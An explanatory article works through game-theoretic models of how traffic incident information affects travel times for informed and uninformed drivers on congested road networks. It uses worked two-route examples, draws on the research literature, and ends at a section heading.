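# The value of incident information on a congested network, to informed travellers, uninformed travellers and everyone together

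## What does it mean for incident information to have value on a congested network?

Incident information is news that a crash, a breakdown or another random event has slowed part of a road network. Drivers get it from navigation apps, radio bulletins and electronic signs, and usually only some of the drivers on a road have it. Economists and transport researchers measure its value by how many minutes of travel time it saves, and for whom. Most of the difficulty is in working out who saves time. On an empty network, a driver who learns of a blockage can take another route without affecting anyone else. When the network is busy, drivers who divert add to the traffic on the other road and relieve the one they left, so the news also affects the trips of people who never heard it.

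Researchers therefore study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They use congestion games, in which each option gets slower as more people take it.

### Two routes and no incident

A small example, with numbers from Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, is enough to show how congestion works before any incident enters. Every hour 5 thousand vehicles travel from one place to another, and two routes connect the places. If f thousand vehicles take route 1, the trip takes

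route 1: 19 + f minutes

route 2: 21 + 2(5 − f) minutes.

The constants, 19 and 21, are the free-flow times, or travel times with no traffic. The slopes, 1 and 2, are the minutes that each additional thousand vehicles adds on route 1 and route 2. Route 1 is therefore faster when empty, and its travel time rises more slowly as traffic increases.

If all 5 thousand took route 1, they would need 24 minutes, and any one of them could do the trip in 21 on the empty route 2. Some would switch, until the two times were equal. That happens when 19 + f = 31 − 2f, which gives f = 4. Four thousand vehicles then use route 1, one thousand use route 2, and everybody takes 23 minutes. This is the user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no traveller can shorten the trip by switching route. It is also called Wardrop equilibrium, after the traffic researcher who stated the principle in 1952. Correa and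 Stier-Moses (2010) explain in *Wardrop Equilibria* that transport planners treat it as the steady state drivers reach after trying out routes, and still use it to forecast the effect of new roads and tolls.

A planner who could assign a route to each vehicle would cut the average trip slightly, from 23 minutes to 22.93. Total travel time is f(19 + f) + (5 − f)(31 − 2f) = 3f² − 22f + 155, which is lowest at f = 22/6, or about 3.67. This assignment of vehicles is called the system optimum.

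| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on route 1 (thousand) | 4 | 3.67 |
| Vehicles on route 2 (thousand) | 1 | 1.33 |
| Time on route 1 (minutes) | 23 | 22.67 |
| Time on route 2 (minutes) | 23 | 23.67 |
| Average time (minutes) | 23 | 22.93 |
| Delay one more vehicle adds to others, route 1 (minutes) | 4 | 3.67 |
| Delay one more vehicle adds to others, route 2 (minutes) | 2 | 2.67 |

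Drivers left to themselves do not settle on the planner's pattern, because everyone on route 2 could save a minute by moving to route 1. And they ignore something when they move, which is the delay they cause to other people. This delay is the congestion externality. For a route whose travel time is t(f), one more vehicle adds

f × t′(f)

minutes to the trips of the others, where t′(f) is the slope. At the user equilibrium an extra vehicle on route 1 lengthens each trip there by only a thousandth of a minute, which nobody would notice, but it does so for 4 thousand vehicles, and the sum is 4 minutes. An extra vehicle on route 2 costs the others there 2 minutes in all. So a driver who moved from route 1 to route 2 would lose nothing and save everyone else 2 minutes between them, yet has no reason to do it. At the system optimum the difference between the two externalities is exactly one minute,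 and it offsets the one-minute difference in travel time.

Here the gap is tiny, about four seconds a trip, but it can be larger. Suppose one road always takes an hour, while another takes an hour multiplied by the fraction of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and spends an hour, whereas an even split would cut the average to 45 minutes. Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof that when travel times are linear functions of traffic, total time at the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum on any network, the ratio reached in this example. With more sharply curved travel times, the ratio has no upper limit.

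The gap matters because news about incidents works by moving drivers between routes. If drivers chose routes that minimised total travel time, better information could only help. They do not, so a change of route that looks good to each driver can add more delay than it removes.

### Incidents, signals and beliefs

Now suppose route 1 is prone to crashes. In the normal state its travel time is 19 + f, as before. In the incident state it is 19 + 3f, so each thousand vehicles adds three minutes. Route 2 is the same in both states. An incident reduces the road's capacity, but Liu and colleagues argue that this has little effect when there is hardly any traffic, so the free-flow time stays at 19.

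All travellers know the prior, p, which is the probability of an incident before any message arrives. A signal is a message about the state, such as a phone alert. It may be perfectly accurate or noisy, and public (all travellers receive it) or private (only some do). An informed traveller learns the state before choosing a route, while an uninformed traveller knows only p. The informed share, λ, is the fraction of travellers who are informed.

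A traveller with a noisy signal has to combine it with the prior probability of an incident. Suppose incidents happen on one day in five, and an app reports the true state 80 percent of the time. The app then reports an incident on 32 percent of days, made up of 16 percent with a real incident and 16 percent with a false alarm. After an alert, the chance of an incident is only one half, because normal days are four times as common as incident days.

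Once travellers differ in what they know, the user equilibrium needs restating. In a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium no traveller can shorten the *expected* trip by switching route, given that traveller's own information. On the two-route network, let u be the uninformed traffic on route 1, which is the same in both states because uninformed travellers cannot tell the states apart. Let n and a be the informed traffic on route 1 in the normal and the incident state. Informed travellers compare actual times:

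normal state: 19 + (u + n) against 31 − 2(u + n)

incident state: 19 + 3(u + a) against 31 − 2(u + a).

Uninformed travellers compare averages over the two states, weighted by the prior:

The comparison is between (1 − p)(19 + u + n) + p(19 + 3(u + a)) and (1 − p)(31 − 2(u + n)) + p(31 − 2(u + a)).

Route choices are in equilibrium when each group uses only the quicker route, or uses both because they take equally long. Informed travellers compare travel times in each state, while uninformed travellers can compare only averages. If nobody is informed, this is an ordinary user equilibrium in average travel times, and if everybody is, there is a separate user equilibrium for each state.

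In many games the value of information is ambiguous because there are several equilibria, and the answer depends on which ones are compared. Congestion games mostly avoid this problem. In *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018) considered networks of any shape with any number of groups, each with its own signal. They proved that as long as travel times rise with traffic, the equilibrium traffic on every road is unique. Each group's expected travel time is also the same in every equilibrium, though individual drivers' routes may differ.

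The basic model makes four simplifying assumptions. Demand is fixed, so the same 5,000 vehicles travel whatever the roads are like. Each traveller is negligible, meaning that a single vehicle has no noticeable effect on anyone else's trip. Travellers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their expected travel time and not about how much it varies, which is a poor description of someone with a plane to catch. Finally, travellers choose only a route, not a departure time. Liu and colleagues defend this last assumption on the ground that drivers now get much of their information when they are already on the road. That is a fair defence for alerts received mid-trip, but less so for alerts received before leaving.

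### Individual, relative and social value

"The value of information" can mean several things, and much apparent disagreement about whether incident information helps comes from mixing them up. Let C₀ be the expected travel time when nobody is informed. When a share λ of travellers is informed, let C_I be the expected time of the informed and C_U that of the uninformed. The average over all travellers is λC_I + (1 − λ)C_U.

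The **individual value** of information is how much a group saves compared with the case in which nobody is informed. It is C₀ − C_I for the informed and C₀ − C_U for the uninformed. Information has a value even for the uninformed, because other people's information changes the traffic they meet.

The **relative value** is C_U − C_I, the uninformed traveller's expected time minus the informed traveller's. Since each traveller is negligible, one person who becomes informed leaves the traffic as it was and simply trades C_U for C_I. The relative value is therefore what that person gains, and the most that he or she would pay, in minutes, for the information. (Liu and colleagues print this formula with the subtraction reversed, but their theorem about its sign only makes sense in the order used here.)

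The **social value** is the fall in the average expected time, C₀ − [λC_I + (1 − λ)C_U].

The value of information to informed travellers, to uninformed travellers and to everyone together is positive when it saves them time, and the three values can easily differ in sign. In an invented example, the average trip takes 24 minutes when nobody is informed. When a fifth of travellers are informed, their trips average 23 minutes and those of the uninformed average 24.5. The individual value is therefore 1 minute for the informed and −0.5 for the uninformed, and an uninformed traveller who bought the app would save 1.5 minutes. The average trip now takes 24.2 minutes, so the social value is −0.2. A survey of app users would find them satisfied even though the average trip had become slower.

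### Why better information cannot hurt a lone decision maker

Negative values look odd at first because information cannot have negative value for a person acting alone, a result that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, ranked one source of evidence above another if it let a decision maker reach every outcome the other did. He showed that this ranking holds whenever someone could reproduce the poorer signal by adding random noise to the better one. He also proved the converse for two possible states, such as a road with or without an incident, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, later dealt with signals that can take any number of values.

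Someone with a better signal can always blur or ignore it and act as if they had the worse one. Every option they had before is still available, so their best choice can only improve or stay the same.

A driver chooses between two roads that are so quiet that other drivers don't affect travel times. The first takes 20 minutes, or 40 if there is an incident, and the second always takes 26. If incidents happen on one day in five and the driver has no information about them, the first road is faster on average, at 24 minutes. With an app that is right 80 percent of the time, the driver takes the second road after an alert and the first road otherwise, and the average falls to 22.72 minutes. A perfectly accurate app brings it to 21.2. An app that is right only 60 percent of the time neither helps nor harms this driver, because the first road still has the lower expected time even after an alert.

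The argument assumes that better information doesn't change the result of each choice, which may not hold when other people are involved. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, illustrate this with two firms that sell the same product. If the firms choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one moves first and the other sees its output before choosing, the second firm has strictly more information but does worse, because the leader produces more, knowing that the follower will adjust. Suppose that the price is 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. Each firm then earns 16 when they choose at the same time, while the leader earns 18 and the follower 9 when one visibly moves first. The follower would like to ignore what it sees, but the leader has no reason to believe that it will.

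On a road network, one driver has too small an effect for anyone to react to, but people do react to the combined effect of many drivers. In the quiet-roads example, the detour took 26 minutes however many people knew about the incident. On a real road, it gets slower with every driver who receives the same alert and makes the same turn. Transport researchers call this concentration.

This explains why the three values behave differently. A single traveller takes everyone else's behaviour as given, so Blackwell's argument applies and learning the state can never be a loss. Wu and colleagues proved a corresponding result for their general networks, that the expected time of an uninformed group is never shorter than that of any other group, whatever the sizes of the groups. The relative value of information is therefore never negative. The individual and social values can be positive or negative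 because they compare two different traffic patterns, one with informed travellers on the roads and one without, and Blackwell's argument does not apply to that comparison.

### Hirshleifer's corn economy

The first well-known example of information that benefits its owner but has no value to everyone together came from economics. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community of identical people who live on corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the year is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad (0.4). They can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit only in a good year costs 0.3 units today, and a claim that pays one unit only in a bad year costs 0.5.

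If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, that person can sell 80 worthless bad-year claims for 40 units, spend the proceeds on good-year claims, and end up with 333 units next year while the neighbours have 200. This profit comes entirely at other people's expense. If everyone learns the news at once, the price of bad-year claims drops to zero before anybody can sell, the price of good-year claims rises, and everyone eats exactly what they would have eaten anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing to find out.

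Information can have negative value. If people hold different amounts of each claim and the news comes out before they have traded, some gain and others lose, whereas trading first would have let them share those gains and losses. Risk-averse people would pay an informant to keep quiet until the market had closed.

Hirshleifer also found that the result does not hold when people can choose what to produce as well as trade what they have. Public knowledge of the coming year then has social value because it lets them put their effort into the right crop. Road traffic is closer to this second economy, since a driver who detours around a crash saves time that need not come at anyone else's expense. The congestion externality takes the place of Hirshleifer's prices, passing part of the benefit or harm of each detour on to travellers who had no say in it. The theory therefore cannot determine whether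 the social value of incident information is positive, negative or zero without details of the roads, the prior and the informed share of travellers.

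## What does incident information gain the traveller who has it?

The two-route network with crashes on route 1 is small enough to solve exactly. As before, 5 thousand vehicles travel every hour. When f thousand of them use route 1, it takes 19 + f minutes in the normal state or 19 + 3f minutes in the incident state, and route 2 takes 31 − 2f minutes. Suppose the prior probability of an incident is 0.2. The figures below are illustrative and follow from the equilibrium conditions for informed and uninformed travellers.

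### The first informed driver

If nobody is informed, drivers expect route 1 to take 19 + 1.4f minutes when it carries f thousand vehicles, because each thousand vehicles adds an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 minutes. They spread over the two routes until the expected times are equal, at 19 + 1.4f = 31 − 2f, which gives f = 12/3.4, or 3.53. Both routes then have an expected time of 23.94 minutes.

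The two routes have equal expected times, but route 1 takes 22.53 minutes on a normal day and 29.59 minutes after an incident, while route 2 takes 23.94 minutes on both kinds of day. So every day some drivers take the slower route without knowing it.

Now one driver gets an app that always reports the true state. This driver takes route 1 on normal days and route 2 after an incident, and expects a trip of

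0.8 × 22.53 + 0.2 × 23.94 = 22.81 minutes.

That is a saving of 1.13 minutes, or 68 seconds, a trip, whichever route the driver used before. Someone who always took route 1 saves 5.65 minutes on one day in five, and someone who always took route 2 saves 1.41 minutes on four days in five. Both average 1.13 minutes a trip because the two routes had the same expected time to begin with.

The saving depends heavily on how likely an incident is. If the probability is p, the first informed driver gains 24p(1 − p)/(3 + 2p) minutes. The gain is zero when incidents never happen or always do, because the driver then has nothing to find out, and it peaks at about 1.52 minutes when p is 0.44. With an incident on one day in twenty, the gain is only 22 seconds.

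### What happens as more drivers find out

Let m thousand drivers be informed, and suppose that they all take route 1 in the normal state and route 2 in the incident state. If u thousand uninformed drivers use route 1, it carries u + m in the normal state and u in the incident state. The uninformed use both routes, so the expected times on the two must be equal for them:

0.8(19 + u + m) + 0.2(19 + 3u) = 0.8(31 − 2u − 2m) + 0.2(31 − 2u).

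This simplifies to 3.4u = 12 − 2.4m, and the traffic on route 1 is therefore

normal state: (12 + m)/3.4

incident state: (12 − 2.4m)/3.4.

The informed spend the normal state on route 1 and the incident state on route 2, so they expect

0.8[19 + (12 + m)/3.4] + 0.2[31 − 2(12 − 2.4m)/3.4] = 22.81 + 0.518m minutes.

Every extra thousand informed drivers adds 0.518 minutes, about 31 seconds, to the trip of those who were already informed, because informed drivers are always on the same road at the same time. The additional informed drivers add 0.29 minutes to route 1 on a normal day and 1.41 minutes to the detour after an incident. Normal days are four times as common as incidents, so the two effects contribute similar amounts to the average. Zhang and Verhoef, in *A Monopolistic Market for Advanced Traveller Information Systems and Road Use Efficiency*, found the same kind of harm in a model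 with a single seller of traffic information, where wider take-up hurt the drivers who already had it.

Each thousand informed drivers also cuts the expected time of the uninformed by 0.188 minutes, which narrows the gap further. The relative value of information is 1.129 − 0.706m minutes. It reaches zero at m = 1.6, so the equal-cost share is 1.6 out of 5, or 32 percent.

| Informed drivers (thousand) | Informed share | Route 1 traffic, normal (thousand) | Route 1 traffic, incident (thousand) | Expected time of the informed (minutes) | Relative value (minutes) |
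|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | about 0% | 3.53 | 3.53 | 22.81 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.68 | 3.18 | 23.07 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 3.82 | 2.82 | 23.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.6 | 32% | 4.00 | 2.40 | 23.64 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 4.00 | 2.40 | 23.64 | 0 |

At the equal-cost share, both routes take 23 minutes on a normal day and 26.2 minutes after an incident. Knowing whether there has been an incident no longer helps anyone choose a route, because the two routes take the same time either way.

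### Why the informed stop moving as a block

Up to this point every informed driver switches route when the state changes, but past it they cannot all do so. Suppose 2 thousand drivers were informed and all still switched. By the formulas, route 1 would carry 4.12 thousand vehicles in the normal state and take 23.12 minutes, against 22.76 on route 2. After an incident on route 1, the detour on route 2 would take 26.76 minutes, against 25.35 on route 1. The informed drivers would knowingly be choosing the slower road in both states, so some of them would stop switching.

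So the traffic that switches between the routes stays at 1.6 thousand however many more drivers become informed. The model doesn't determine which drivers switch. With 2.5 thousand informed, 1.6 thousand of them might switch while the other 0.9 thousand take route 2 every day. Those 0.9 thousand could instead take route 1 every day, with more of the uninformed taking route 2 in their place, and traffic and travel times would be the same.

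Once the share of informed drivers passes the point where informed and uninformed drivers have equal trip times, an informed driver's trip takes 23.64 minutes, compared with 23.94 if nobody were informed. The individual value of information is therefore 18 seconds. But uninformed drivers save the same 18 seconds, so an informed driver would lose nothing by giving up the information.

The equal-cost share is the difference between the traffic on route 1 in the two states when everyone is informed, as a fraction of all traffic. Here that is 12(1/3 − 1/5)/5, or 32 percent. How often incidents happen affects how much the first informed driver gains, but not how many drivers can share in the advantage before it runs out, because the prior doesn't appear in the formula. The share does depend on how severe the incidents are. If a crash raised the slope of route 1 from 1 to 8 instead of to 3, the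 share would rise to 56 percent, because more traffic would have to change routes.

Wu and colleagues open their paper with a similar example. The slopes are again 1, 3 and 2, but the free-flow times are equal and total traffic is one unit. Their formula gives an equal-cost share of 2(1/3 − 1/5), or about 27 percent. One line of the example seems to contain a misprint, because it gives the same expression for traffic on route 1 in both states, with the incident-state slope in the denominator. Using the normal-state slope for the normal state makes the traffic 2/3, not 2/5. Their own formulas for the two groups' route choices add up to 2/3.

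These results assume that uninformed drivers know how many others are informed and take this into account when they choose, whereas Liu and colleagues let beliefs about other travellers differ.

### Any network and several information services

Drivers on real networks use different apps, which vary in quality. In the general model of Wu and colleagues, each group of travellers subscribes to its own information service. A service may be more accurate than others in some states of the network and less accurate in others, and the signals of different services may be correlated. All travellers know how likely each combination of state and signals is, but they see only the signal from their own service.

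Their main tool is a potential function, which gives each traffic pattern a number that is lowest at equilibrium. For each road, state and combination of signals, they add up the travel times as vehicles join the road one after another. The first vehicle counts at the free-flow time, and each later one at the slightly longer travel time when it joins. They then sum these totals over all roads, states and combinations of signals, weighting each by its probability.

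Total travel time, by contrast, counts every vehicle at the final, most congested time. When one driver changes routes, the potential function changes by the difference between the two routes' travel times. That difference is all the driver cares about, and it leaves out the delay to everyone else. If any driver could save time by switching, the switch would lower the function. At its minimum, therefore, nobody can save time, and the traffic pattern is a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium. Because travel times rise with traffic, the function is bowl-shaped in the traffic on each road and has only one lowest point.

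On the two-route network, let x be the traffic on route 1 in the normal state and y the traffic in the incident state. The potential function is then

130 + 0.8(1.5x² − 12x) + 0.2(2.5y² − 12y).

Only informed drivers can behave differently in the two states, so x − y cannot exceed m, the number of informed drivers in thousands. Without that limit, the minimum is at x = 4 and y = 2.4, a difference of 1.6. When m is below 1.6, the limit binds and the equilibrium is the lowest point it allows. The only effect of informing another driver is to loosen the limit slightly.

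The relative value of one service over another is the rate at which the minimum of the potential function falls as travellers switch from the second to the first. Adding a traveller to a group raises the minimum by that group's expected travel time, and removing one lowers it by the same amount, so a switch changes the minimum by the difference between the two groups' expected times. In the two-route example, the minimum is 108.82 with nobody informed and 107.92 at the equal-cost share. It falls at first by 1.13 per thousand drivers who become informed, then more and more slowly until it is flat.

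Wu and colleagues proved that the relative value of a service never rises as its group grows at the expense of another. This follows from how the minimum potential changes with group size. Mixing the equilibrium patterns for two group sizes half and half gives a possible pattern for the size halfway between, and its potential is no higher than the average of the two original potentials. The minimum, as a function of group size, therefore never curves downwards, so if it falls as the group grows, the fall can slow but not steepen. Wu and colleagues note that Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan had seen the same decline in relative value in 1991, in a simulated traffic corridor with a single informed group.

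**Size thresholds.** A group's signals can reroute no more travellers than the group contains. Wu and colleagues call a group minor when this limit binds, which means that every route has some signal under which none of the group uses it. In the two-route example, informed travellers are minor when they make up less than 32 percent of all travellers. With all other groups held fixed, the possible splits of travellers between any two groups fall into at most three ranges. In the two outer ranges, one of the groups is minor and has the shorter expected trip. In the middle range, neither limit binds, both groups expect the same travel time, and moving people from one group to the other doesn't change traffic. Wu (2017) had earlier proved this for networks with two information services in *Effect of information in Bayesian congestion games*.

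The more accurate service can be the worse one to have. In one example in the 2018 paper, one service is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, with independent errors. Solving the equilibrium conditions shows that users of the more accurate service have shorter trips than users of the other when they make up less than about 17 percent of drivers, and longer trips when they make up more than about 96 percent. If almost everyone uses the more accurate service, a lone user of the less accurate one saves about 0.32 minutes a trip. This is because traffic has already adjusted to the more accurate service's messages, including the false ones, until they no longer help anyone choose a route. Traffic has not adjusted to the less accurate service's messages, so they are still useful.

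Correlation between services matters for the same reason. When Wu and colleagues gave two services the same 75 percent accuracy and identical messages, the number of drivers using each made no difference to travel times, since all the drivers had the same information. When the services' errors were independent, the number using each did affect travel times, even though the services were equally accurate.

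The thresholds also explain why an uninformed group never has a shorter expected trip than an informed one, as Blackwell's argument suggested. An uninformed group receives no signal, so its traffic is the same in every state. Because information moves none of its traffic, it can never be the minor group. Users of a more accurate service have no such guarantee against users of a less accurate one, because they cannot copy choices that depend on messages they don't see.

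Informed travellers can also keep their advantage until everyone has the information. In another of their examples, an incident strikes one of two routes, each with probability one half. The affected route takes 10 minutes plus one minute per unit of traffic on it, the other takes 1 minute plus the same amount for traffic, and total traffic is one unit. The clear route takes 2 minutes even with every vehicle on it, so all informed travellers use it. Uninformed travellers expect a trip of 6 minutes, however many others are informed. Informed travellers expect 1.5 minutes when few are informed and close to 2 when nearly everyone is, so the relative value never drops below 4 minutes. The equal-cost share is small where congestion on the detour is severe compared with the delay from the incident. Where the detour has plenty of room, the two groups' costs may not become equal at any share below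 100 percent.

### Who subscribes, and at what price

If drivers can choose whether to be informed, they can use the relative value to judge whether becoming informed is worth the trouble. Wu and colleagues modelled this choice as a two-stage game in which travellers pick a service and then a route. In equilibrium no traveller wants to change service, so all the services in use have the same expected travel time, and no unused service has a shorter one. Wu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium adoption rates are exactly the group sizes that minimise the potential function.

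If the service is free on the two-route network, adoption could settle anywhere from 32 to 100 percent of drivers. Below 32 percent, uninformed drivers can save time by subscribing, so the share grows. From 32 percent up, nobody gains by subscribing or cancelling. A free app used by all drivers is therefore not necessarily more useful than one used by a third of them.

If the information has a price, drivers subscribe until its relative value, the time a subscriber expects to save compared with a non-subscriber, falls to that price. The price can be converted to minutes at the rate at which drivers trade money for time. If the app costs the equivalent of half a minute a trip, the informed share m settles where 1.129 − 0.706m = 0.5, at about 18 percent. Subscribers then expect a trip of 23.27 minutes plus the fee, which equals the 23.77 minutes everybody else expects. Nobody subscribes at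 a price above 1.13 minutes.

A company with no costs that wanted to maximise revenue would charge about 0.56 minutes and sell to 16 percent of drivers, half the equal-cost share. In this example, that adds less than four seconds to the average trip compared with a free app. Gubins, Verhoef and de Graaff also found that the harm from monopoly pricing of information appeared small to negligible in *Welfare effects of road pricing and traffic information under alternative ownership regimes*, a game-theoretic study of road owners and information sellers.

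Transport researchers studied adoption well before navigation apps. Yang (1998), in *Multiple equilibrium behaviors and advanced traveler information systems with endogenous market penetration*, divided drivers into those with a device that found the quickest route and those without one, who sometimes took longer routes by mistake. He showed that the share of equipped drivers has a unique, stable equilibrium. In *Modeling user adoption of advanced traveler information systems*, Yang and Meng (2001) modelled how the share grows towards its upper limit. Growth in their model depends on the price and on the time that equipped drivers save over unequipped ones, which is the relative value.

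In *Endogenising demand for information in road transport* (1996), Emmerink, Verhoef and colleagues modelled travellers who buy information whenever its private benefit exceeds its cost. They found a strict Pareto improvement, meaning that people gain and nobody loses. In the two-route example, subscribers and non-subscribers also both do better than the 23.94 minutes they would expect if nobody were informed, even with a fee of half a minute.

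In *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information* (2024), which models traffic through the day, drivers who subscribe to travel time forecasts gain a larger advantage over those with ordinary information as subscribers become more numerous, while the average driver's experience gets worse. In such a market, nothing would stop adoption before everyone subscribed, and a company paid by subscription would have every reason to encourage it. Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this finding, because it applies to a model in which traffic has no time dimension and drivers choose only a route. The equal-cost share is therefore a property of a class of models, and planners should not assume that adoption will limit itself.

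The largest navigation services are free, but drivers may have to look at advertisements to use them. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) mentions earlier work on platforms that compete through either advertising or subscriptions. If drivers find the advertisements a nuisance, they act like a small fee, and adoption stops where the nuisance equals the time saved.

### Drivers who dislike uncertainty

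So far travellers have cared only about their expected travel time, but many people also mind not knowing how long a trip will take. De Palma and Picard (2005), in *Congestion on Risky Routes with Risk Averse Drivers*, cite simulations of the Paris region in which unpredictable travel times harmed drivers about as much as the time they lost in congestion. A driver who is indifferent to risk prefers a road that takes 10 minutes on good days and 20 on bad ones to a road that always takes 15, as long as fewer than half the days are bad. A risk-averse driver chooses the risky road only if bad days are rarer than that.

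It seems natural that such drivers would get the most out of incident information. De Palma, Lindsey and Picard (2008) showed in *Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium* that the most risk-averse can be the ones who lose. Their network has a safe route, whose travel time depends only on its traffic, and a risky route, which is fast and uncongested on good days and slow and congested on bad ones. Drivers range from risk-neutral to extremely risk-averse. The authors compared four regimes:

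- **No information.** Drivers know only how often bad days occur.
- **Private information.** A single driver learns the state for free.
- **Free information.** Everyone learns the state for free.
- **Costly information.** Anyone can learn the state for a fee.

The value of information to a driver was measured as the fixed number of extra minutes of travel the driver would accept each day in exchange for it. For a risk-neutral driver, this equals the expected time saved. For a risk-averse driver, it also reflects any change in how much travel time varies.

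In their numerical example, 10,000 drivers travel and one day in five is bad. The risky route takes 20 minutes on a good day. If every driver is risk-neutral, then without information 8,000 take the risky route and all 10,000 expect a 26-minute trip. Free information for everyone saves each driver 3.46 minutes, while private information would save its one recipient 4.80. As on the two-route network with crashes, private information saves more because a lone informed driver finds the safe route as empty as usual on a bad day, while drivers who all learn the news meet more traffic there.

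With realistic variation in risk aversion, the less risk-averse two thirds take the risky route when there is no information, and the rest take the safe one. The safe route costs them more than three extra minutes on average, which they accept for the sake of a trip that always takes 27.8 minutes. Free information then has these effects:

| | Drivers who took the risky route | Drivers who took the safe route |
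|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 6,654 | 3,346 |
| Expected time without information (minutes) | 24.46 | 27.80 |
| Expected time with free information (minutes) | 22.54 | 22.54 |
| Average time saved (minutes) | 1.92 | 5.26 |
| Average value of the information to them (minutes) | 2.60 | 1.38 |

The drivers who save the most time value the information least. When information is free, everybody takes the risky route on good days, which takes 20 minutes, and on bad days traffic divides until both routes take 32.7 minutes. This is better in every way for drivers who already used the risky route, because their bad-day trips used to take 42.3 minutes. Drivers who used the safe route used to take 27.8 minutes every day, and now take 20 minutes on most days and 32.7 on some. Those among them who care most about the worst case, almost 10 percent of all drivers, are worse off. Ignoring the information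 would not give them back their steady 27.8-minute trip, because other drivers respond to it by filling up the safe route on bad days.

When drivers have to pay for information, those with intermediate risk aversion buy it and switch routes from day to day. The least risk-averse take the risky route every day without buying information. The most risk-averse take the safe route every day and don't buy either. They are most sensitive to bad days, and the fee would make those days worse because an informed driver takes the safe route on a bad day anyway and has also paid for the information. In the example, the number of buyers falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at a price of 5.88 minutes.

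When information carries a fee, drivers who always take the risky route benefit because buyers leave it on bad days. They benefit less than they would if information were free, because more drivers would then leave. Most buyers gain, and they gain more when the fee is lower. The most risk-averse drivers lose whenever anyone buys, because buyers crowd onto their route on bad days. Some very risk-averse drivers may be willing to pay for the information and still be worse off than if it had never been for sale.

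Private information benefits every driver who could receive it, and always by more than free or costly information would. It can be valuable even where incidents are very rare. On the two-route network with crashes, the first informed driver's gain shrinks to zero as the probability of an incident does. But de Palma and colleagues proved that if there is no upper limit to risk aversion in the population, the highest value any driver puts on private information stays above a fixed amount however rare bad days become. In their example that amount is 5 minutes, the difference between 25 minutes on an empty safe route and 20 minutes on the risky one. A very cautious driver takes the safe route to avoid the rare bad days, and with private information could save those 5 minutes on nearly every trip.

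The authors acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the set-up. They assume that people feel about uncertain travel times as they do about uncertain costs, and say there is little evidence on whether this is so. The finding that the most cautious travellers don't buy information also relies on a safe route that is better than the risky route at its worst. If every route could fail, cautious drivers would have no such alternative, and information might be worth more to them.

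Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends on how drivers differ. When de Palma and colleagues combined heavier traffic, frequent bad days and strong risk aversion, nearly 30 percent of drivers lost from free information, but it was still worth just under a minute per driver on average. The total became negative only when they split the population into 5,000 risk-neutral drivers and 5,000 extremely risk-averse ones, and the net loss was then equivalent to only 2.8 percent of the travel time that the information saved.

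## Do uninformed travellers gain or lose when others are informed?

Wu and colleagues proved that uninformed travellers never have shorter expected trips than informed ones. But uninformed travellers can still gain, lose or be unaffected compared with when nobody has the news, as three small worked examples show.

Each example starts from the previous section's indifference condition, that the two routes have equal expected times for uninformed drivers as long as some of them use each route. The m thousand informed drivers again take route 1 in the normal state and route 2 in the incident state, up to the equal-cost share.

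### A crash that narrows the road

Start with the capacity incident from the previous section, in which a crash on route 1 raises the slope of its travel time from 1 to 3 on one day in five. The indifference condition gave route 1 a traffic of (12 + m)/3.4 thousand vehicles in the normal state and (12 − 2.4m)/3.4 in the incident state. The average over the two states is

0.8(12 + m)/3.4 + 0.2(12 − 2.4m)/3.4 = 3.53 + 0.094m.

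Route 2 takes 31 minutes less 2 minutes for every thousand vehicles on route 1, whatever the state. Its expected time, which is also the expected time of every uninformed driver, is therefore

31 − 2(3.53 + 0.094m) = 23.94 − 0.188m minutes.

So the uninformed gain about 11 seconds a trip for every thousand other drivers who learn the news, up to the equal-cost share.

Uninformed drivers on route 1 gain on average because informed drivers leave the route when it is blocked. For every thousand informed drivers, an uninformed driver on route 1 loses 0.29 minutes on a normal day, when the informed drivers all use that route, and saves 2.12 minutes after an incident, when they all leave it. Normal days are four times as common as days with an incident, but the saving is about seven times as large as the loss.

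Liu and colleagues also found that uninformed drivers gain on a network with these numbers, although the uninformed drivers in their model hold a different belief about what the informed drivers know. They note that Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan had seen the same effect in a simulation.

### A delay of fixed length

The next example changes only the kind of incident. It still happens on route 1 one day in five, but it now adds 6 minutes to the trip and leaves the slope at 1, as a signposted diversion might if it made the route longer but no narrower. Route 1 takes 19 + f minutes in the normal state and 25 + f in the incident state, and route 2 still takes 31 − 2f.

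If nobody is informed, drivers expect 20.2 + f minutes on route 1 and 31 − 2f minutes on route 2. The two times are equal when f = 3.6, which gives an expected time of 23.8 minutes.

With m thousand informed drivers and u thousand uninformed drivers on route 1, the indifference condition is

0.8(19 + u + m) + 0.2(25 + u) = 0.8(31 − 2u − 2m) + 0.2(31 − 2u).

This simplifies to u = 3.6 − 0.8m. Route 1 then carries 3.6 + 0.2m thousand vehicles in the normal state and 3.6 − 0.8m thousand in the incident state. The average is 3.6 thousand for any m, so uninformed drivers' expected travel time is 23.8 minutes however many others are informed.

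The informed expect

0.8(22.6 + 0.2m) + 0.2(23.8 + 1.6m) = 22.84 + 0.48m minutes.

The first informed driver saves 0.96 minutes a trip, but this saving falls to zero at m = 2, when 40 percent of all drivers are informed. From then on, both routes take 23 minutes on a normal day and 27 after an incident, and the expected time is 23.8 minutes for everyone, the same as when nobody is informed. Informed drivers cancel out one another's savings, and uninformed drivers gain nothing.

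### The rule for straight-line travel times

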